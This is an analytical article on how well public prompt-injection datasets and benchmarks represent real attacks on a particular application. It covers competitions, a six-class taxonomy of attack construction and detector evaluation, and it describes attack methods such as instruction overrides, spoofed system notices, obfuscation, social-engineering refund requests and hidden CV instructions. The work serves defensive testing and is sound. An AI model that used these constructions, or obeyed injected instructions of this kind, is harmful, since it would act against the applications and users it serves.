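# How well public prompt-injection datasets represent attacks on a particular application

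## What it means for an attack dataset to represent an application

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, in which text written by the attacker makes the model act against the instructions of the application or its user. Since the term appeared in 2022, researchers and companies have published more than twenty public datasets of such texts, which developers use as tests. A team about to launch a chatbot runs a few thousand of these prompts through it and counts how many succeed, while a team about to buy a filter counts how many the filter catches.

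That count describes the collection. Whether it also predicts the results of attacks on a particular product depends on how closely the collection resembles inputs from that product's own attackers and customers. Checking this resemblance requires a more exact definition of it.

### How an application assembles its context

An invented airline assistant can serve as an example. It reads customers' messages and attachments about their trips, looks up bookings and issues refunds. The airline's developers have given it standing instructions to keep to the airline's business, follow the fare rules, and pay a refund only when the account holder asks for it.

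For every reply, the application assembles a text called the context and passes it to the model. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, divides the context into a system prompt (the developers' instructions), a user message, and data segments such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. An agent is an application whose model can call tools and act on what they return. In an agent, the program around the model also adds the conversation so far and the earlier tool calls to the context (*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, 2026). When a customer claims the cost of a hotel after a cancelled flight, the context in the airline's application might contain the refund rules, her message, her booking record and the text of the receipt she attached.

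Developers often assemble prompts with a template, a fixed text with slots for the parts that change. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the result as a single flat stream of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in which the model has to infer which passages carry authority. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary of several vendors' documents, vendors intend developer instructions to outrank user messages, and tool outputs and retrieved documents to have no authority. But the model has to learn this ranking, and no mechanism outside the model enforces it.

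David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate from the command so that the database never runs it. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it is given. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in the CV asking for approval, which the model may obey.

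Model developers use role tags to mark which parts of the context come from the user, a tool or another source. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags influence models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags, trained a small classifier to tell the tags apart from the model's internal activations, and applied it to a short conversation about gardening. In one open-weight model, the classifier still identified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, at 85 percent on average, when the whole conversation was tagged as user input. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most.

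If style matters that much, an attack written like the airline's customer messages or back-office notices may work better than a stock phrase from a public list. The experiment did not test this directly, but it gives a reason to expect that the same attack will succeed at different rates in different applications.

### Injections, jailbreaks and detectors

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text into the chat. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or an attached file, and the user is usually the victim.

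Sources define prompt injection differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for text from a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a security company's review of public datasets, describes a malicious user whose prompt is taken for new developer instructions, which is direct injection. Two datasets with "prompt injection" in their names may therefore contain very different attacks.

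A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce content that its safety training refuses, such as hate speech. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and HiddenLayer found the two mixed together in both datasets and conversation. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish them by what the attacker has to overcome, which is the model's safety training for a jailbreak and an instruction from an application or a user for an injection. Without such an instruction, there can be no injection, however the text is phrased. Making a translation tool write computer code is an injection even if the code is harmless.

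Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in who the attacker is. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the jailbreaker is typically the user, who directly controls the model's input. *LocalAlign* (2026) adds that jailbreak inputs consist only of system and user prompts, while injection (by which it means indirect injection) needs external data. It also says that injection attackers have a much wider range of goals, because they can plant instructions to do anything the application is able to do.

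Jailbreak sets and injection sets therefore test different things. A jailbreak set lists forbidden requests, and a good score means that the model refuses them. An indirect injection set has to supply a task and data containing the attacker's text, and a good score means that the model carries on with the task. The airline's assistant could refuse every request in a jailbreak set and still pay a refund to a stranger, because safety training doesn't teach a model to refuse to issue refunds. Damianakis and Psounis left dedicated jailbreak benchmarks out of their merged corpus on similar grounds, since those prompts come with no developer rules to override.

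Many developers also put a detector in front of the model, which is a classifier or a second language model that labels incoming text as an attack or as benign. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a typical scheme. The detector scores each sentence of a document from 0 to 1, the developer sets a threshold, and the application deletes every sentence that scores above it before the agent reads the rest. Other detectors return one label for the whole text.

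### HiddenLayer's claim

HiddenLayer's review, written for people who have to choose a detector, mostly rates individual datasets. But HiddenLayer also says that the attacks that do real harm to a given application will probably look "far more domain-specific and harder to distinguish from benign traffic" than the prompts in any public dataset. If that is right, a detector could do well on even the best dataset in the review and still miss the attacks that matter to its owner.

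HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in the claim that free datasets are inadequate. It develops an injection detector, and in the same review it offers customers datasets, consulting and red-teaming, which means staging attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The claim may well be true, but the review contains no measurement of it. In the review's one experiment, HiddenLayer gave samples from four datasets to three language models and counted refusals, but it warns that the most dangerous attacks produce no refusal because the model complies. The claim therefore rests on the company's professional experience and needs independent evidence.

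OpenAI, whose own systems face these attacks, provides some support for the part of HiddenLayer's claim about attacks that pass for ordinary traffic. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters practise on staff. According to OpenAI, classifiers that screen an agent's inputs don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind, often because they lack the necessary context. One example is an email from 2025 that reads like a colleague's follow-up on restructuring paperwork. In testing, it worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's messages. OpenAI doesn't report how often classifiers miss such attacks or compare the attacks with those in public datasets.

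### Four comparisons between a dataset and an application

An attack success rate measured on a dataset is an estimate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that what the rate estimates depends on the distribution of attack goals, the criteria for success, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including the attacker's information and resources. If any of these changes, the rate estimates something else. The paper discusses comparisons between systems and between jailbreak methods, but the same reasoning applies when a developer uses a rate from a public dataset as a forecast for one product.

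For a detector, benign traffic also matters, because the detector must not flag it. A dataset can therefore match or differ from an application in four ways: the attacks, the benign traffic, the rule for what counts as an attack, and the share of traffic that is malicious.

A generic attack is written without any knowledge of the application it reaches, such as an order to drop all previous instructions and print a set phrase. A targeted attack uses the application's domain, tools, data or rules. Someone targeting the airline's assistant, for example, would know that it can pay refunds and that customers attach receipts. Testing a detector only on generic attacks doesn't show whether it would catch targeted ones. Earlier security research had a similar problem. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences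 and found that sampling bias was at least partly present in 90 percent of them. Sampling bias here means that the data do not sufficiently represent the real problem.

A dataset's benign messages also need to resemble the application's ordinary traffic. An airline's customers, for example, demand money back, write in a hurry and forward other people's emails. If the benign messages are general-knowledge questions instead, a detector can score well by learning how their topics differ from those of the attacks. Arp and colleagues show how large a similar effect can be in detecting malicious Android apps. They trained a classifier on harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese app markets, and it found 96.4 percent of the malware. When they took the malware from Google's store too, the figure dropped to 84.6 percent. One of the five features that best marked an app as harmless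 was the web address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned where apps came from. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent, which would not have revealed the problem on its own.

Suppose the airline's assistant reads a sentence asking it to refund a booking to a certain account. The request is legitimate if the account holder typed it, but it is an attack if a swindler hid it in a forged hotel receipt that the customer attached in good faith. No label on the sentence alone can be right in both cases. Liu and colleagues point out that whether an instruction is malicious depends on the user's query and the surrounding context, and that most existing detectors of such instructions look only at the untrusted text. Other cases are less clear. A customer who falsely says that an earlier refund never arrived is trying to cheat the airline, but the message overrides no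 instruction, so the airline has to decide whether its detector should catch it or leave it to the refund system's checks. A public dataset's labels already reflect its makers' answers to such questions.

A dataset may contain a much larger share of attacks than the application receives. In one benchmark that HiddenLayer recommends, 40 percent of the prompts are attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found a little over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. The share in an airline's inbox could be higher or lower than on the web, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 40 percent. The difference matters mainly because false alarms can outnumber real detections when attacks are rare.

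A dataset can match the application on one of these comparisons but not on another. For example, a dataset of real customer messages with generic attacks pasted into them would represent the airline's benign traffic well but its attackers badly. HiddenLayer's claim is about the attacks and their distance from the benign traffic, and has little bearing on the other two comparisons.

### The measures

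Suppose the airline tries a detector on 100 attacks and 1,000 benign items, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign items | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The ten it missed are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2 percent. Both figures depend on the detector's threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise either figure but never reduce it, so recall means very little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

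AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen benign item; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two benign items score 0.6 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The measure is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over thresholds that no airline would use, including those that would block half its customers. Arp and colleagues recommend considering the curve only up to a false-positive rate that the operator can tolerate.

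The attack success rate describes the whole application, not just the detector. Of the ten attacks that got past the detector, the model might follow four, and a spending limit in the refund tool might stop one of those. Three of the 100 attacks then reach their goal, so the success rate is 3 percent even though the detector missed 10 percent. The figure also depends on how many tries count as one attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some studies report a single attempt per goal, while others report the best of many. An attacker who wants a refund has no reason to stop after one failed try, and an attack that works 5 percent of the time will succeed at least once in twenty independent tries about 64 percent of the time.

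## What the public datasets contain and how they were made

Most public prompt injections were written for hacking competitions. PICorpus, which Damianakis and Psounis merged from twenty public datasets and released with their survey in October 2026, contains 444,498 distinct texts, about 94 percent of which are competition entries. The entrants wanted to win, and each competition's rules influenced what they wrote. Datasets from other sources have different biases.

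### Competition logs

The HackAPrompt competition drew more than 2,800 people in 2023 (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, 2023). Each of its ten challenges was a prompt template for an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, with a slot for the contestant's text. Contestants always had to make the model print "I have been PWNED" (hackers' slang for having lost control of a system) or reveal a key hidden in the template. The organisers chose these aims because a program can check them and because they didn't want contestants to generate harmful content.

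The scoring also affected the prompts. Shorter prompts earned more points, and success against ChatGPT counted double. ChatGPT tended to print the phrase and then add more text, which counted as a failure, so one team padded its input with thousands of tokens to leave room for only a very short answer. Someone trying to get a fraudulent refund from the airline's assistant would not need to do this, because extra text after the refund was issued would not reverse it.

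Schulhoff and colleagues argue that the fixed phrase is a fair stand-in for more harmful goals, because a contestant who can force an exact phrase might also be able to force a malicious tool call, which has to be just as exact. They concede that printing a general phrase differs from extracting specific information. An attacker who wants a refund also has to find out which tools the application has and what its rules allow, which the contest never required.

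In Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera, players try to talk a model into revealing a password. Gandalf and a variant called Mosscap supply 221,900 of the texts in PICorpus, half of the total. Lakera has not published its raw Gandalf logs, which contain more than 40 million submissions.

In Tensor Trust, another game from 2023, players both defend and attack. A defender writes instructions meant to make the model refuse access to anyone without a code, and other players try to make it say "access granted" or reveal the code. *Tensor Trust* (2023) reports 126,808 attacks, of which 69,906 are distinct, and 46,457 defences. Some of the repetition probably comes from the game's design. According to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), players could read every attack on their own account, and the designers expected them to reuse the ones that worked. The game also used only a few models,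 which are now old, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the defending model in 78 percent of the attacks on other players.

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, object to using either HackAPrompt or Tensor Trust as a main benchmark. They think a detector can learn to recognise the style of the games and still miss data theft and social engineering. All three work for GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which runs a detector for public-service chatbots.

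### Templates in simulated tasks

Researchers test indirect injections by building simulated tasks that already contain the attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes three well-known benchmarks of this kind. BIPIA tests indirect injections in retrieval and tool-use scenarios, InjecAgent tests them on agents that call tools, and AgentDojo provides a whole environment in which an agent carries out tasks.

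These benchmarks reproduce much more of an application than a list of prompts does, but they contain few attack texts. Damianakis and Psounis count 62 distinct instructions in InjecAgent and 46 in AgentDojo. Some larger benchmarks reach their size by recombining a smaller set of texts. Agent Security Bench (ASB) puts each of 400 requests into five wrappers to make 2,000 templates. A detector could catch all 2,000 by learning to recognise the five wrappers, without learning much about injections.

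The benchmarks are also of little use for estimating how often a detector would block real customers. Shire and Kim point out that the benchmarks measure how the whole system behaves under attack and don't treat the false-positive rate as a primary result.

### Small labelled sets and repackagings

Some datasets combine attacks with benign prompts and label both, which makes them convenient for testing detectors. One of the best known, from the company deepset, has 662 prompts in English, German and French, 37 percent of them malicious. According to HiddenLayer, most of the attacks try to provoke politically biased speech, so the set is mainly useful for testing political guardrails. The Qualifire benchmark has 5,000 prompts, mostly in English. It labels 40 percent of them "jailbreak", a label that covers both prompt injections and jailbreaks based on role-play.

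Le and colleagues also criticise the benign prompts in such sets. In deepset and two similar collections, these are often greetings or short factual questions, so a detector can score well by flagging words such as "ignore" and "override". That detector would raise false alarms on complicated but legitimate instructions. Another team built the NotInject dataset to measure this error, using benign prompts that contain such trigger words.

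Other datasets repackage earlier ones. Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) built theirs, described in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, from HackAPrompt's practice log. They removed very short inputs, duplicates and inputs from the hardest levels, then treated every remaining input as an attempted attack. For benign examples, they split passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia articles, into single sentences. They balanced the attack and benign examples and published the resulting dataset.

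Shaheer and colleagues replaced the word "PWNED" with random strings so that a classifier couldn't rely on it. But the two halves of the dataset still differ greatly, since one consists of people giving orders to a chatbot and the other of encyclopedia prose. A classifier could separate them by origin alone, like the one that partly learned which store its Android apps came from.

### How much of the application a record keeps

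Datasets also differ in how much of the application they record around each attack. Deepset's prompts are text with no application context. SPML, from which PICorpus takes 12,541 texts, pairs user messages with the system prompts of the chatbots they address. AgentDojo includes tasks and tools. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a competition in which contestants sent emails meant to hijack a simulated assistant. The release it describes contains the assistant's instructions, the user's queries and the other emails in the inbox.

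A label can depend entirely on this context, as with the airline's refund request. In one HackAPrompt challenge, the template contained a hidden key and an order not to reveal it. Several teams got the key with a two-token input that named it, an input that is not an attack in any other setting.

HackAPrompt's original records keep the template, the model's answer and whether the attempt succeeded. Shaheer and colleagues reduced each record to a text and a true-or-false label, which removed the information that had made the text an attack. Anyone who later uses such a set to test a detector for one application can't check the labels against any rule, and for the airline the labels would often be wrong.

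### HiddenLayer's ratings

HiddenLayer sorted twelve datasets into three groups. Most are named after accounts on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and data.

| Dataset | Rows | Labels | HiddenLayer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended** | | | |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 60% benign, 40% "jailbreak" | Little label noise |
| xxz224 | 3,750 | None | Benign inputs combined with varied attack strategies |
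| yanismiraoui | 1,000 | None | Several European languages, simple attacks |
| jayavibhav (safety) | 60,000 | Benign, injection, harmful request | Mixes benign and malicious prompts |
| **Use with caution** | | | |
| jayavibhav (injection) | 327,000 | Half benign, half injection | Few attack techniques |
| deepset | 662 | 63% benign, 37% malicious | Mostly political |
| **Not recommended** | | | |
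| HackAPrompt | 602,000 | None | Weak attacks with one narrow goal |
| cgoosen (two sets) | 82 and 83 | 14% benign, 86% malicious in the first | Probably one contestant's entries |
| geekyrakshit | 535,000 | Half and half | Merged from other sets, unreliable benign labels |
| imoxto | 535,000 | None | HackAPrompt repackaged, noisy at the harder levels |
| Mosscap | 280,000 | None | Narrow goal, much repetition |

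HiddenLayer's ratings aren't entirely consistent. It marks HackAPrompt down for having no labels, but two of the datasets it recommends have none either. Its complaint about HackAPrompt's narrow goal is more convincing. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has a similar list, but its groups and descriptions follow HiddenLayer's too closely to count as a second opinion.

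HiddenLayer used its refusal experiment to check these ratings. It tested the models on three datasets that it considered good and on HackAPrompt, with about 250 samples on average for each combination of model, label and dataset. The models rarely refused the benign prompts. They refused HackAPrompt's prompts much less often than the attacks from Qualifire and yanismiraoui, which HiddenLayer took as confirmation that HackAPrompt's attacks are weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused less than the other models throughout, though HiddenLayer attributes its low refusal rate on yanismiraoui to a fault in the grading.

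The strongest attacks also produce no refusals, so the refusal check selects prompts that are suspicious enough to trigger a refusal but too weak to succeed.

HackAPrompt's low score also has a simpler explanation. Its organisers deliberately chose a harmless phrase, and a model with no rule against printing it has no reason to refuse. The refusal rate mostly reflects how offensive the request is, but the technique used to make a model comply might work just as well for a refund request. An injection asking for a refund would probably also get few refusals, and so look like poor data by this measure.

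### Age, duplicates and failed attempts

Public attacks lose their value as a test once developers have seen them. HiddenLayer notes that defenders train detectors on the known attacks, which inflates recall, and that model developers fix the weaknesses the attacks exploited. An application tested on an old list may therefore have a low attack success rate only because its model is newer than the list. HackAPrompt's contestants, for example, attacked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Flan-T5-XXL. Schulhoff and colleagues call the contest data a snapshot and had already found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time.

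Duplicates make datasets look bigger than they are. Damianakis and Psounis started with 868,374 records and removed 423,876 of them, or 48.8 percent, as exact copies. Nearly all of the copies came from two sources. TaskTracker, a dataset of instructions planted in documents, shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190. Submissions to a 2024 capture-the-flag contest (a hacking competition with a prepared target) at the security conference SaTML shrank from 131,637 to 47,682. The check compared texts byte by byte, so it treated attacks that differed by a single comma as distinct. If a developer splits such data at random into training and test sets, near-copies of the same attack can end up in both, and the detector can score well on them by memorization.

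Competition logs also contain many records that are not attacks. HackAPrompt's log contains greetings, and *LLMail-Inject* warns that contestants may have sent harmless messages to see how the defences would react, making it hard to tell which submissions contain an injection. Damianakis and Psounis say the same about competition data in general, and especially about Mosscap.

About 2 percent of the real attempts in PICorpus achieved their objective. The rate was 1.4 percent for LLMail-Inject (2,027 of 148,514 distinct submissions) and 4.9 percent for the SaTML contest (2,354 of 47,682). Damianakis and Psounis consider this consistent with their hypothesis that successful attacks are rare among all possible texts, even when people are searching for them.

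How the organisers collected the texts matters at least as much. A contestant may try hundreds of variants before one works, and the log includes them all. HackAPrompt recorded practice prompts separately from final entries, and 7.7 percent of the 560,161 practice prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2 percent of the 41,596 submitted ones. Both rates come from the same contest, so neither can be used as an estimate of how often an attacker succeeds.

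A test set of mostly failed attacks can make a detector look much better than it is. A detector that flagged every failed submission from LLMail-Inject and the SaTML contest but missed every successful one would have a recall of 97.8 percent. If the dataset records which attacks succeeded, a developer can avoid this problem by reporting recall on them separately.

### Six ways to construct an injection

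Damianakis and Psounis made PICorpus to find out how attacks are built. They kept the attacker's request fixed and asked which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They identified six, which became the classes of their taxonomy, PIAtlas, and grouped 34 techniques under them.

Suppose an attacker wants the airline's assistant to refund a booking to the wrong account. The attacker can simply give the order, perhaps adding that earlier instructions no longer apply (instruction manipulation). They can also make the order look like a notice from the booking system (structural spoofing) or write it in code or another language (obfuscation). They can give a reason for it, such as a supervisor's approval (social engineering), or claim that the assistant is in a test environment (scenario framing). They can also demand an answer in a fixed form that leaves no room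 to refuse (output coercion). An attack may combine several of these techniques.

Damianakis and Psounis classified 8,663 templates, which are attack texts with the attacker's specific request removed where possible. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks, which they call the curated templates. The other 4,000 were a random sample from the first phase of LLMail-Inject, where contestants could adapt their attacks to a defended system. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, labeled the templates and had to quote the words that justified each label.

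To check the labels, the first author classified 300 templates without seeing the model's answers or the source of each text. Agreement on classes was 0.97 by micro-F1, which equals 1 when no labels are missed or wrongly added. Agreement on the finer techniques was 0.92, but the full set of techniques matched on only 56 percent of templates. The class labels are therefore reliable enough for comparisons, but the technique labels need more caution. No second person checked the labels, and the first author had helped to devise the taxonomy.

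The table shows the percentage of each source's templates that contain each class. The sources include the examples that Greshake and colleagues used to introduce indirect injection in 2023.

| Source | Setting | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | Agents with tools | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
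| BrowseSafe | Documents, web or email | 1,079 | 99 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 |
| TaskTracker | Documents, web or email | 730 | 100 | 23 | 12 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| SEP | Documents, web or email | 544 | 100 | 16 | 12 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| PIArena | Documents, web or email | 495 | 97 | 42 | 15 | 40 | 4 | 57 |
| CyberSecEval 2 and 3 | General | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 |
| InjecAgent | Agents with tools | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
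| AgentDojo | Agents with tools | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Agents with tools | 24 | 96 | 29 | 13 | 33 | 67 | 71 |
| Greshake and colleagues | Documents, web or email | 20 | 100 | 85 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | General | 19 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | Agents with tools | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| PromptInject | General | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
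| All thirteen benchmarks | | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| LLMail-Inject sample | Competition | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

The survey has four findings. The first is that attacks usually combine techniques, but from few classes. The median curated template uses three techniques from two classes, and 77 percent of curated templates use only one or two classes. The second is that the classes are very unevenly represented. Nearly every template manipulates instructions, while only 5 percent use obfuscation. Damianakis and Psounis stress that this imbalance reflects what dataset makers chose to write, not how dangerous each class is.

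Their third finding is that AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, which researchers often use to test defences for agents, each cover only two to four of the six classes. A class counts as covered if at least 5 percent of a benchmark's templates use it. None of the four contains any scenario framing. Good results on one of these benchmarks therefore show that a defence resists some constructions, and a developer can see from the table which ones were not tested. In Agent-SafetyBench, another common benchmark, 20 of the 24 templates are jailbreaks and the other four just give instructions, although it seems to cover all six classes.

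The rows are also not all independent, because some datasets share templates. Of the 544 templates from SEP, which tests whether models can separate instructions from data, 542 also appear in TaskTracker, so testing a detector on both mostly repeats the same test.

### Benchmark attacks and competition attacks

Fourth, the last two rows of the table show that LLMail-Inject's contestants used structural spoofing in 76 percent of templates, compared with 35 percent in the benchmarks. They also used obfuscation more often (69 percent against 5) and social engineering more often (67 against 29), but scenario framing less often (4 against 14). Damianakis and Psounis conclude that people who can observe a defence turn to the techniques that benchmarks underrepresent.

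They corrected the percentages for labelling errors using the 300 templates classified by hand. This lowered the competition's estimates to 59 percent for social engineering and 63 percent for obfuscation, but no difference changed direction.

A larger problem is that ASB supplies 43 percent of the curated templates and contains no social engineering or obfuscation. Calculating from the published figures, removing ASB raises social engineering from 29 to roughly 52 percent of the benchmark templates, close to the corrected 59 percent in the competition. Most of that social engineering comes from a single benchmark, BrowseSafe, so the difference in social engineering depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. The differences in obfuscation and structural spoofing hold up much better, because without ASB the benchmarks still have only about 9 percent obfuscation and 32 percent structural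 spoofing.

The percentages describe what contestants tried, and most of their attempts failed. Heavy use of obfuscation shows that contestants thought it would get past the defences, but doesn't show that it did. The sample also over-represents submissions that triggered the assistant's email tool, and it combines different kinds of scenarios and defences. Damianakis and Psounis say that the finding rests on one competition and needs repeating on others. Even so, a developer has good reason to add obfuscated and spoofed attacks to a test built from benchmarks.

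### What PICorpus leaves out

PICorpus contains only datasets with the MIT licence, which allows anyone to redistribute them. Its twenty datasets don't include HackAPrompt, Tensor Trust, BIPIA, deepset or Qualifire, so the survey's percentages don't describe some of the collections that developers are most likely to use. English is over-represented. About 93 percent of the indirect injections come from LLMail-Inject, so most of them target email assistants. An airline worried about forged receipts will find few attacks written for a similar situation.

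PIAtlas also classifies attacks without regard to what the attacker asks for or how the text reaches the model. This makes it possible to compare attacks on very different applications, but a targeted attack is likely to differ most from a generic one in these two respects. For example, a test set could cover all six classes without containing any attack that mentions a booking.

### The case for public data

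The survey also gives a reason to keep using public data, since the same few constructions keep turning up. Damianakis and Psounis checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications of attacks and found none that required adding a seventh class to their six. They also examined thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products from 2024 to 2026. All thirteen used instruction manipulation, five also used structural spoofing, and none needed more than three classes to describe. In many, the inventive part was where the attack was hidden, such as in a comment that human reviewers couldn't see.

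Tensor Trust provides more direct evidence. It tested several strategies from its game on real applications that had little in common with the game, and the strategies made it easier to construct working attacks. Public data can therefore help someone attack the airline, and a developer who tests against the same constructions can find weaknesses before the attacker does.

Software may still treat two attacks differently when they have the same construction. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to turn each curated template into a list of numbers, instructing it to represent the template's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic, and then sorted the lists into ten clusters. Two templates with the same set of techniques landed in the same cluster 98 percent of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3 percent of the time if they came from different ones. Pairs picked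 at random shared a cluster 15 percent of the time. Each benchmark's wording affected the clustering more than the construction did, and a detector trained on that benchmark could easily learn the wording instead.

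## Whether detectors trained on public datasets work on datasets they have not seen

A detector that has learned only a benchmark's wording can still do well in the usual test. Developers commonly pool several public datasets, shuffle the texts, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. The training and test sets then both contain texts from every dataset, so anything that helps the detector recognise a dataset during training also helps it in the test.

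Suppose the pool consists of Mosscap attacks and benign messages from the Enron corpus, a public archive of one company's business emails. A detector could label the whole test set correctly by checking whether a text looks like an office email. That detector would let through any attack in the airline's inbox that looked like an office email.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much test results are inflated when a detector is tested on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on. The study uses 18 public datasets, two of which Fomin merged for most of the tests, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a detector can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from.

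### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin's alternative is to keep a whole dataset out of training. Machine-learning researchers already tested models on new domains in this way, and Fomin applied the method to attack datasets:

1. Collect K datasets, D₁ to D_K, with every text labelled malicious or benign.
2. Set one dataset, Dᵢ, aside.
3. Train a new detector on the other K − 1 datasets.
4. Use it to score every text in Dᵢ.
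5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other datasets, training from scratch each time.
6. Report the result for each dataset, then pool the scores from all K rounds and calculate one AUROC.

The result for dataset Dᵢ is M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ), where f₋ᵢ is the detector trained without Dᵢ and M is the chosen measure. Pooling is necessary because AUROC compares attacks with benign items, so it is undefined for a dataset that contains only attacks. On such a dataset, accuracy equals recall, and on an all-benign dataset, it equals 100 percent minus the false-positive rate.

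The method needs K training runs. Each takes minutes for the simple classifiers in Fomin's study, but training a large model K times could be impractical. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a variant that requires less training, with one training pool of three public datasets and three fixed test sets that differ from it.

Researchers who test a detector on datasets left out of its training may not make that their main result. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their own detector on 16 public benchmarks and reported a recall of 95.4 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, using a random split of the rows. They also left out one dataset at a time, but only as a diagnostic. One benchmark, whose prompts have an unusual role-playing structure, scored far below the average.

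### The size of the gap

The detectors in Fomin's study are linear probes. Fomin fed each prompt to an open-weight language model and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of the user's message. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, produces 4,096 of these numbers at its final layer. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The language model stays unchanged.

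The datasets supply about 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests and jailbreaks as well as injections, so the results are about malicious prompts in general.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where each random fifth of the data serves once as the test set. With whole datasets left out, the AUROC was 0.912. At 0.996, the probe ranks a random malicious prompt below a random benign one about once in 250 pairs, and at 0.912 about once in 11. Fomin found similar or larger gaps on three other models:

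| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. For the three models other than Llama, Fomin also picked the layer with the best accuracy on the left-out datasets. That choice uses the test data, so the true gaps may be slightly larger.

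Six datasets come with an official test set. For these, Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy after training on the same source with its accuracy when the source was missing:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, source in training (%) | Accuracy, source left out (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
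| Enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences mean little. The large differences would matter to anyone buying a detector. All the Enron messages are benign, so every one flagged is a false positive, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.8 to 17.4 percent when the probe had never seen Enron emails.

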